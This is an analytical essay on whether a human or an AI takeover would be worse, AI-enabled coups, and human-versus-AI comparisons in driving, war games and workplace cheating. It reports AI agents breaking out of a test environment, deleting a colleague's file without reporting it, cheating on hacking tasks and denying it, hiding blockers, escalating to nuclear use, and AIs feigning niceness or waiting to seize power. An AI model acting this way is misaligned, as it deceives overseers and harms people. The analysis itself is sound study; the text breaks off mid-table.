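In a rough 2025 note, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

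Davidson first compares how people and AIs get their values. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from bad behaviour that others don't notice. Developers can decide what to reward in an AI, and they can watch its actions, and even its reasoning, far more closely than anyone can watch a child's. He also thinks today's models are more patient and less selfish than most people, though how they behave in tests is a separate question.

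An important weakness in this argument is that an AI that was good at seeming nice would get the same rewards as one that was nice. A revision to Forethought's note reflects this. The January 2025 version claims that developers only ever reward AIs for *being* nice and helpful. By May, the note claimed that developers only reward AIs for *appearing* nice and helpful during the later part of training that uses human feedback.

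Even if AIs are nicer than people on average, the AIs that would seize power may not be nicer than the people who would. Davidson draws a narrow bell curve for human values and a wide one for AI values, with a line marking how bad an agent's values must be for it to take over. The AI curve is wider because we know much less about what AI values will be.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why the width of the distribution matters. Suppose each agent has a score for how good its values are by human standards, and only agents that score below −2 seize power. Human scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and AI scores follow one with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. For a distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, let *z* = (−2 − *μ*) ÷ *σ*. The share of agents that seize power is Φ(*z*), and their average score is *μ* − *σ*φ(*z*) ÷ Φ(*z*),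 where Φ(*z*) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *z* and φ(*z*) is the curve's height at *z*.

| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| *z* | −2 | −1.5 |
| Share below −2 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Average score of those below −2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |

The AIs are better on average, but they fall below the line about three times as often and are worse when they do, only because their scores are more spread out. If human scores also had a standard deviation of 2, 15.9% of people would fall below the line, those people would average about −3.1, and human rulers would be worse than the AIs. Davidson thinks the bad end of the human curve could be long, because people vary so much in how moral they are.

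The percentages also mean different things for the two groups. People differ from one another, so if 2.3% of them were below the line, that would be nearly 190 million people. Hardly any of those people get the chance to rule, which protects everyone else. The spread in AI scores mostly reflects our uncertainty about what training will produce. If one model ran everywhere, the 6.7% would be closer to the chance that all its copies would be bad at once. The probability of a takeover also depends on who has the opportunity, so neither figure measures it.

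### Obedience and goodness

Davidson himself thinks a line based on values is "not quite the right way to think about it". An agent with excellent aims might still seize power to achieve them. Whether it does depends more on how much it respects the law and other people's freedom, and on whether it lets people correct it or switch it off. AI researchers call this willingness to accept correction "corrigibility", which roughly means obedience.

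Carlsmith makes a similar point in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He thinks safety will depend heavily on whether an AI rejects opportunities to disobey, and much less on whether it wants exactly the same future as we do.

If so, a takeover by an AI shows that its training in obedience failed but is weaker evidence about the rest of its values. We can add this to the example by giving every agent a second score, for obedience, and supposing that the least obedient 2.3% of humans and 6.7% of AIs seize power. The correlation between obedience and good values, *r*, is 1 if the two always go together and 0 if they are unrelated. If both scores are normally distributed, the average value score of those who seize power is −2.37*r* for humans and 1 − 3.88*r* for AIs.

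| Correlation between obedience and good values | Human who seizes power | AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The AI is now the better ruler whenever the correlation is below about two-thirds. The correlation may also be higher for humans than for AIs. A person who wants to rule the world is likely to be vain and ruthless, whereas an AI might be disobedient just because obedience is hard to train. With a correlation of 0.6 for humans and 0.3 for AIs, the average is −1.4 for humans and −0.2 for AIs.

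All these results assume that AIs start with a mean of 1. If their mean were −1, an AI that seized power would average about −2.2 even with a correlation of 0.3, much worse than the human's −0.7. Obedience weakens the effect of selection, but the comparison still depends on how good AI values would be before selection.

### Alien values and training for task success

Davidson expects AI to have goals that people would recognise and mostly approve of. He thinks the world divides naturally into certain concepts, which both humans and AIs will learn. Carlsmith adds that language models, which learn from human writing first, understand ideas such as honesty before developers try to instil them. By contrast, our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them care about it.

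Several readers of Forethought's note on LessWrong disagreed. One pointed to neural networks that learned goals nobody intended. For example, a network meant to recognise tumours in photographs learned to recognise rulers instead. This is weak evidence that AI goals will be alien, because a ruler is an ordinary human concept, but it does show that an AI can learn a goal that people understand and that is still wrong.

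Another reader argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, so training would reveal very little about them. If this is right, it undermines the assumption that AIs start out better than people on average.

Davidson worries most about what developers will reward. Early chatbots got much of their character from training to be helpful, honest and harmless. He expects future systems to spend far more of their training on tasks a computer can mark, such as writing software. That could give an AI a strong desire to solve hard problems, a dislike of anything the task doesn't require, or an aversion to a clock that shows it running late. None of these drives is malicious, but an AI that took over with them might fill the future with efficient activity of no value to anyone.

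Even so, Davidson expects an AI with some training in kindness to create a lot of value while wasting much of the future. As a remedy, he suggests that a company could train an AI programmer in a simulated firm with colleagues and customers, and sometimes reward it for how it treated them, instead of training it alone on automatically marked tasks.

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Davidson is right if alignment turns out to be easy but wrong if it is hard, because AIs would then be both more likely to take over and likely to have worse values when they do. He thought alignment would be fairly easy if training mostly imitated human text, with a little feedback from people, but he expected developers to rely more on rewarding results. Developers now do so much more, which makes the favourable starting point in the worked example harder to assume.

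Carlsmith's optimism about AIs with strange motives doesn't settle this dispute either, because it is about preventing a takeover rather than what would follow one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that such motives would be fatal in a sufficiently powerful AI. Carlsmith replies that an AI could follow instructions safely despite them, much as image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make. But he accepts for the sake of argument that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force, the result could be worth almost nothing.

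### What a human or an AI would do with the world

The worked example reduces each ruler to a single score, but human and AI rulers might be bad in different ways. A human ruler could be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson thinks those who seize power are especially likely to have dark triad traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. An AI with strange goals would have no reason to torture anyone for its own sake. But tyrants often hurt people to gain or keep power, and one who already had total control and unlimited wealth would have less reason to do so.

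Extinction seems more likely under an AI than under a human ruler, since almost no one wants humanity to die out. A defender of Davidson's view replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed the cooperation of millions of people, but with AI, a ruler like him could replace anyone he disliked, and perhaps nearly everyone. The response was that most human desires involve other people. Rulers who want to be loved and rulers who want everyone to cower both need other people around. AI companions might satisfy them just as well, though this would be a remarkable change in human nature.

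The strongest reason to prefer the human ruler is that people might recover from a human takeover. A ruler can die or have a change of heart, and as long as other people are alive, someone may eventually restore their freedom. Davidson objects that the ruler would ask AI how to make the regime permanent. The advice might include how to avoid dying. That makes recovery less likely, but recovery is impossible after extinction.

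Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI capable of taking over the world would probably avoid disastrous mistakes that a human might make, such as mishandling threats from a rival. But he concedes that a human who followed good AI advice could avoid them equally well, so this argument counts mainly against rulers who are too proud to take it.

These differences favour the human ruler if extinction is the worst outcome, and the AI if lasting, deliberate cruelty is worse. One reader of the note found that its arguments made human takeover look better in expectation, though with a lot of uncertainty, which seems fair. Davidson's case is more convincing as a reason to stop assuming that any human ruler would be better than any AI.

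### Human non-alignment

A ruler wouldn't have to be a tyrant for most people to hate the result. AI Impacts calls this the human non-alignment argument:

1. People who broadly agree about good outcomes in today's world might, with much more power, choose outcomes that others would consider catastrophic.
2. AI may give some people or groups the power to bring about futures closer to the ones they would choose.
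3. The result may therefore be catastrophic by the standards of most other people.

The blogger Scott Alexander explains the first step with the railway lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all stop at the same places. Further on, one goes to Richmond and another the opposite way to Warm Springs. Similarly, someone who wants to maximise pleasure and someone who wants to obey God can agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is right. But with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with creatures in drugged bliss, and the second with temples.

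Carlsmith quotes this comparison while asking whether a common argument about AI also applies to people. According to Yudkowsky, human value is fragile, so a future that lost one part of it could be worthless. If people lost the capacity for boredom, for instance, they might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. Yet some of Carlsmith's friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky would call worthless. If small differences in values are enough to make an AI's preferred future as worthless to us as one full of paperclips, then most people's preferred futures might be that worthless to one another.

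Carlsmith doesn't believe ordinary differences between people's values are disastrous. He thinks very many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and far more would leave everyone alive. He suggests that if these differences aren't disastrous, that may be a clue about how disastrous similar differences would be in an AI. The fragility argument then needs a further reason why AI's values would differ from ours in a worse way than ours differ from one another's.

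AI Impacts lists two objections to this argument. The first is that people's values might be fairly similar, perhaps after a lot of reflection. Similarity that depends on reflection would help only if rulers reflected, and power doesn't seem to encourage that. The second is that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. The printing press and public education also gave people more power to pursue their own ideas of the good, but few would call them existential risks.

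This objection is sound against the argument as AI Impacts states it, but it doesn't account for how the power is distributed. Education spreads power among millions of people who can oppose one another, whereas AI could give nearly all of it to one person. A similar reply applies to an objection in the LessWrong thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* that if adding powerful beings with different values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad too. According to the objection, hardly anyone would be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. That is probably true, but each new person, unlike a dictator, has only a tiny share of the world's power and usually contributes work that benefits others.

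### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how one person could gain that much power without the soldiers and officials whom even dictators have needed until now. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson notes that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. He thinks AI could make coups possible in those democracies too.

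A head of state could replace soldiers with machines that obeyed only one person. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him or her. Those systems could build the same loyalty into the systems they designed, and some of these could eventually run an army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup. Davidson estimates that 1% of a leading company's computers could then do the planning work of a million talented people.

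The dangers from human and AI rulers can also combine. A leader who used AI to stage a coup might be wrong about whom the AI was loyal to. If the coup succeeded, the AI could later remove the leader and keep power for itself. Until then, it could be unclear which kind of takeover had occurred, because the leader would appear to be in charge while the AI waited for a better moment to act.

The LessWrong post about the report *AI-enabled coups* says that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A critic replied that in that case a human takeover might be good news, because it could end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Suppose an AI takeover has a 15% chance and would destroy all the future's value, so the expected loss is 15%. A coup that removed that risk but lost 10% of the value would then look like an improvement.

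The reply to the critic was that a coup would also remove many of the people who might stop a misaligned AI. The leader would have to rely on AI to seize power, and couldn't easily ask people to supervise it when most of them opposed the plan. Suppose the 15% comes from a 30% chance that the AI is misaligned and a 50% chance that people would stop it if it were. After a coup, nobody would stop it. The expected loss would then be 37% instead of 15%, with 30% from the cases where the AI kept power and 7% from the other 70% of cases, where it handed power to the leader.

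The figures are invented, but the reasoning behind them is persuasive. In most cases where AI faithfully handed power to the leader, it would never have taken over anyway, so the coup would have done little to prevent a takeover.

An AI that wasn't plotting anything could also cause a catastrophe that the leaders using it didn't want. Geoffrey Miller, replying to Panickssery's post, imagines a government that orders an AI to weaken an enemy's ability to attack. The AI follows the literal wording, disables power stations, dams and air traffic control, and kills millions of people within hours. The enemy then releases its own AI. Comparing human and AI values would miss this danger, which comes from fear, haste and badly worded orders.

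Some precautions reduce the danger from both human and AI rulers. Forethought recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties, share their best systems with several independent institutions, and protect those systems even from their own senior executives. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. An audit for hidden goals may find them whether a chief executive put them there or they arose by accident in training.

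## People and AI systems in the same situation

Cerf and Waytz propose judging AI by whether it is "better than humans" at a task. This standard is easier to apply than a comparison of future world rulers, because researchers can give people and AI systems the same task today and see which does better.

Cerf, a neuroscientist, and Waytz, a professor of management, responded in 2023 to open letters that warned of extinction or called for a pause in AI research. They accept that the dangers are real but argue that people have limited attention for threats, so alarm about AI distracts from the humans who already do what people fear AI will do. They also call AI the best tool for reducing a bigger danger, human decision-making. The evidence for their five main cases varies a lot in quality.

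| Case | Evidence they cited | Did it compare people with machines? |
|---|---|---|
| False news | A study of 126,000 stories on Twitter, 2006 to 2017, which blamed people more than automated accounts for the spread of false ones | Yes |
| Nuclear decisions | War games in which senior leaders leaned towards catastrophic attacks; their own trials of AI | They say so, but give no figures |
| Biased judgments | Bail decisions by judges and by an algorithm; faulty algorithms in hiring and health care | Yes for bail |
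| Driving | Human error in 98% of US crashes; a forecast that driverless cars would cut this by 76% | No |
| Security breaches | Human error in 95% of breaches | No |

The percentages for driving and security are little help in judging whether machines would do better. In 2023 people did nearly all the driving and office work, so they would have caused nearly all the errors however careful they were. Comparing people with machines requires the number of errors each makes per mile or per task.

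The bail study is much better evidence. It found that an algorithm could make pretrial release decisions with less racial bias and better results for public safety than judges. Even this finding relies on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them.

Cerf and Waytz also point out that prejudice is much easier to correct in an algorithm than in thousands of doctors. An algorithm that the insurer UnitedHealth used to score patients' health risks underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it measured illness by the cost of care and American society spends less on care for Black patients. Once researchers had found the fault, they could easily correct it.

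Two of the cases are now out of date. The Twitter study ended five years before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't show how much false news AI now writes. Cerf and Waytz thought the only worrying AI attacks were those that imitated people to trick them. But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a test environment and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

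### Driving

Driving is now the strongest case, though it was one of the weakest in 2023. The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table gives the reduction in crashes with a reported injury, compared with human drivers over the same distance. The figures for the first 56.7 million miles come from HumanProgress.

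| Type of crash | Over 56.7 million miles | Over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 96% | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 93% | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 92% | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 82% | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 82% | 82% |
| Side impact | 74% | 82% |

Over the longer distance, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had. These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. About 3 crashes killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. The earlier study had found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

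Rear-end collisions fell least, by 48%, probably because a careful driver can do little about a car coming from behind. Because the other types fell more, rear-end collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crashes, explains that, conversely, a type that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of it.

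Calculating the human benchmark takes as much care as counting Waymo's crashes. Waymo's researchers started from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the cities where Waymo operates, and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. The comparison corrects for this, which raises the human rate from roughly 2.6 to 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which would still be about 74% lower than the human rate without the correction.

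IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adjusts driverless car companies' crash reports to match what ordinary drivers report to the police. IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body that American insurers fund. Its researchers removed crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Only 22% of the 736 crashes remained.

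Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car driving without human supervision, over about 50 million miles. People drove 222 billion miles in the same places, and Waymo's crash rate per mile was 68% lower than theirs. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

Waymo's safety advantage seems to have little to do with its cars being newer than many that people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety aids.

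The 76% forecast that Cerf and Waytz cited therefore looks about right for Waymo on city streets. But Waymo's record can't be generalized to other driverless systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source system called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their mileage.

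Even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few for a confident comparison of deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so that distance would involve only about three deaths at the same rate.

### War games

In a war game, players act as leaders in an invented crisis and choose what to do. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models of the time. In this game, Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and each team advises the president on when to fire and whether to use a new AI-guided weapon. The president uses the weapon whatever the team advises. It misfires and causes casualties among the militia, and the team must then plan what to do next.

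Each model simulated 80 games. The researchers classified possible actions as aggressive or de-escalating, and calculated how often a team's second move was aggressive, depending on its first move.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalating first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

After a calm start, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were probably more aggressive than the experts, while GPT-4's difference from the experts was well within the margin of error. But in the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. The newer models weren't closer to the experts than GPT-3.5, which chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

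The researchers had told the models to imitate a team of people, so the game tested how well the models predict human decisions as much as how well they make their own. The models had an obvious weakness as imitators, because their decisions did not change significantly when the instructions described every player as a strict pacifist rather than an aggressive sociopath.

A smaller exercise suggested the opposite. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, a committee of people and a committee played by GPT-4 handled the same crisis over a disabled American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. The institute found that the people consistently escalated, while GPT-4 played defensively and tried to limit any confrontation. There was only one committee of each kind, so the difference may have come from the particular people involved.

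The main studies of newer models have no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention it was free to ignore. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, the crisis escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, which could destroy a country. No model chose to give in or withdraw.

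GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but with a deadline it escalated much further and won 75% of the time. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war, though it had not chosen that in either. Random accidents built into the game turned its final warning in one case, and its limited nuclear campaign in the other, into a full attack.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for a single decision in each of 76 written crises, with several variations. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were to threaten or use nuclear weapons, but fewer than 2% were to use them. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

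The difference between Payne's 95% and this 2% is smaller than it looks, because the 95% is a share of games and the 2% is a share of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The rest of the difference must have other causes, such as the accidents in Payne's games and the way each side reacted to the other.

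The rules of a war game may affect escalation as much as the choice of model does. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game about two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The AI players found peaceful ways out, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list. They therefore can't say which difference explains the results.

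Goals can't be the whole explanation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier game in which every model escalated, even when the 14-day simulation began with no conflict. But if goals matter this much, people with the same goals might escalate too. Settling that would require human players in the same game. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record is a poor substitute because leaders in a real crisis fear real deaths, unlike players in a game.

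This leaves little support for Cerf and Waytz's report that AI did better than people in nearly all the nuclear decision scenarios they had tried, mainly because people who reconsidered usually came to agree with the AI's choice. They did not give the number of players or scenarios, so nobody can check this. The two published experiments with human players differ on whether people or AI were more aggressive, and both used models that are now old.

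Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human answers to compare with. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, also lacks a human comparison and proposes that policy students or experts play the game with the same roles and eight actions.

A model might also behave differently because it is being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that war games are useful for exposing failures but can't show that a model is safe enough to advise on a real crisis.

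### Cheating and misconduct at work

Companies increasingly give AI agents long tasks to complete on their own, and some agents cheat. In December 2026, the AI security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

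OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, nearly eight times that of Gemini 4 Neon. These rates vary too widely to give a single AI cheating rate to compare with a human one.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Each task was to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system without breaking the rules. 凤凰网 reports that the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for the answer, and some attacked systems that weren't part of the task.

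In one run, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that reached internet services outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alarm but did no damage. The institute cautions that such behaviour doesn't mean a model intends to deceive as a person might.

The Hugging Face breach was far more serious, but those agents were also trying to pass a test. Agents can also misbehave in less obvious ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes "blocker deception", in which an agent doesn't mention an obstacle that stopped its work, such as a missing file. GPT-6.2 Astra did this more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two of OpenAI's tests, although GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

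None of these rates has a human baseline, because there seems to be no study that gave people the same tasks. People cut corners at work, and psychologists have found that many will lie about the roll of a die to earn a little money. But lying about a die is very different from deleting a colleague's files, which could get a programmer fired. Professional programmers probably would not cheat in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs, but nobody knows whether they would cheat in fewer than 0.8%.

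### What a fair comparison needs

People and AI systems should face the same task, with the same instructions, tools and time limit. The result also depends on which people are chosen. Around 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver, so a sober, attentive driver is a harder standard for Waymo to beat than the average driver. The average driver is the right standard if robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers, but may be too easy a standard if they mostly replace professional taxi drivers.

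A comparison also has to account for exposure, meaning how much driving or other work each side did. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reported incidents involving driverless cars by the miles that companies drove in California, and gets 1.67 per million miles. Human drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The driverless figure overstates how often those cars crash, because it includes near misses, software faults and incidents outside California. Reports of misbehaving agents should likewise be divided by the number of runs, since one breach like the one at Hugging Face would imply a much higher rate in a thousand runs than in a billion.

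Counting the severity of cheating as well as its frequency can reverse a comparison between people and AI systems. Suppose an office worker cheats in 5% of tasks and does £10 of damage each time, while an AI agent cheats in 1% and does £100 of damage each time. The agent cheats a fifth as often but does twice as much damage, on average £1 per task instead of 50p. Gray Swan's headline rate counts every run with cheating equally, whether the damage was trivial or serious.

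Errors that every copy of a model shares are the hardest to allow for. League and Dawson agree with Cerf and Waytz that AI in war games should be judged against human play, not perfection. But they point out that running one model a thousand times only measures its bias more precisely. Averaging over many people removes some of their individual quirks, but averaging over copies of a model doesn't, because they all have the same ones.

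Suppose 10,000 clerks check invoices, and each has a 1% chance of missing a new kind of fraud. If their errors are independent, about 100 will miss it, with a standard deviation of about 10. Now suppose 10,000 copies of one model do the job, each also with a 1% chance of missing the fraud, but either all of them miss it or none do. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 995, because there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 copies miss the fraud.

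Real cases will fall in between. If *N* workers each have a chance *p* of error, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance in the number of errors is *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]. In the invoice example, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to 100. A test that compared only average error rates would not show this increase.

Human errors can be correlated too, as in a bank run or where a prejudice is widespread. A shared fault is also easier to repair, as with UnitedHealth's algorithm, if someone finds it before it does too much harm. Driverless cars had a mild correlated failure in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and many Waymo cars stopped in the road at the same time. Crash rates per mile don't measure this kind of failure.

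### Routine work and the risk of takeover

Even a perfectly fair comparison of people and AI systems doing routine work would not establish how large the risk of AI takeover is. A robotaxi has no opportunity to seize power, and its software doesn't make long-term plans. An AI agent doing office work might make such plans while doing its job well, like the spy in Carlsmith's example who is a reliable embassy clerk.

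Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would seize power if it could. Suppose also that such a model would cheat in 5% of ordinary tasks, and a trustworthy one in 1%. After 100 tasks without cheating, the chance that the model is dangerous is

0.1 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ ÷ (0.1 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰),

or about 0.2%. That would be very reassuring. But if a dangerous model hid its aims and cheated only as often as a trustworthy one, the chance would stay at 10% however many tasks it completed.

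Some evidence suggests that small and large misconduct go together. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Cawley (2026) draws a similar conclusion in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. This makes cheating a useful warning sign, though a model hiding its aims might not show it.

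A model's record can also mislead when the model isn't hiding anything. Anyone who had seen GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without a deadline would have thought it too timid to start a nuclear war. Testers can try more situations, but they can't test a model by giving it real power over the world, and a capable model may recognize a simulation.

Measuring the rate of a rare event also takes a very large number of tests. If a model had 1,000 realistic opportunities to seize power and took none of them, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 0.3%, the usual 95% upper limit. That would be an excellent error rate for an office assistant, but at that rate the model would be 95% likely to try to seize power at least once in another 1,000 opportunities.

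## Weighing a steady death toll against a chance of extinction

Violence kills some people every year, while extinction would kill everyone at once but might never happen. One way to compare the two dangers is by expected deaths, the number of deaths an event would cause multiplied by its probability.

### The break-even probability

Suppose violence kills *D* people a year and *N* people are alive. If the yearly chance of extinction is *p*, the expected deaths from extinction are *pN* a year, which equals the deaths from violence when *p* = *D* ÷ *N*. With 600,000 deaths, slightly below the current toll of homicide and organised violence, and 8.2 billion people, *p* is about 0.007%. Over a century, this yearly chance adds up to 1 − (1 − 0.000073)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

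Someone who cared only about expected deaths should therefore consider a 0.7% chance of extinction this century as bad as a hundred years of murder and war at today's rate. At the rate Rummel estimated for killing by governments in the twentieth century, about 70 deaths per 100,000 people a year, the equivalent chance of extinction would be around 7% a century.

The same method can be used to compare violence and extinction with illness. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) describes a report on threats to health up to 2100 by a commission of the medical journal The Lancet. The commission estimates that policy could still prevent the loss of 23 billion years of healthy life to obesity. If extinction cost each person now alive 40 healthy years, the total loss would be about 330 billion years, so the preventable loss from obesity is equivalent to a 7% chance of extinction. By this measure,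 obesity is a bigger problem than ordinary violence and, on many forecasts, than extinction by AI.

### What expected deaths leave out

Few people would accept that ranking without qualification. One reason is that extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, an example that the non-profit Globaia retells. After the first war, the survivors' descendants rebuild civilisation over several centuries. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, although the second kills only another 1% of humanity.

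If each of ten future generations of today's size counts as much as the people now alive, extinction is eleven times as bad as the simple sum implies, and the break-even probability falls from 0.7% to about 0.07% a century. Some philosophers reject this step because they hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that people who never exist lose nothing. On their view, the break-even probability stays at roughly 0.7%.

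People may also think that a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand separate ones, because a disaster can destroy whole communities and the institutions that would help survivors recover. One way to represent this is to raise the number of deaths in each event to a power slightly greater than 1. If the power is 1.1 and each violent death counts as a separate event, the break-even probability falls about tenfold, again to roughly 0.07% a century. The opposing view is that each victim loses just as much no matter how many others die at the same time.

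Uncertainty about the probability also matters. Estimates of *D* might be wrong by a fifth, but estimates of *p* could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Someone might be 90% confident that the chance of extinction this century is 0.01% and think there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. The expected value of *p* is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%. This is above the break-even point, even though the likeliest figure is only a seventieth of it.

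Expected deaths also give no weight to a takeover that kills nobody.

### Forecasts of extinction by cause

Whether AI exceeds the break-even level depends on forecasts, and most of these are carefully considered opinions. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction is hard to forecast because it would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened.

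In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 6. He put the chance from misaligned AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. These figures are his own judgments, made after long study of the subject.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more systematic attempt. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions) to estimate the probability of various disasters. Ezra Karger, the study's lead author, explains in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it asked about extinction and catastrophe separately. It defined extinction as a fall in the world population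 to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

The table compares Ord's estimates with the tournament's medians. The experts in each row specialised in that cause, except in the last row, which covers experts of every kind.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
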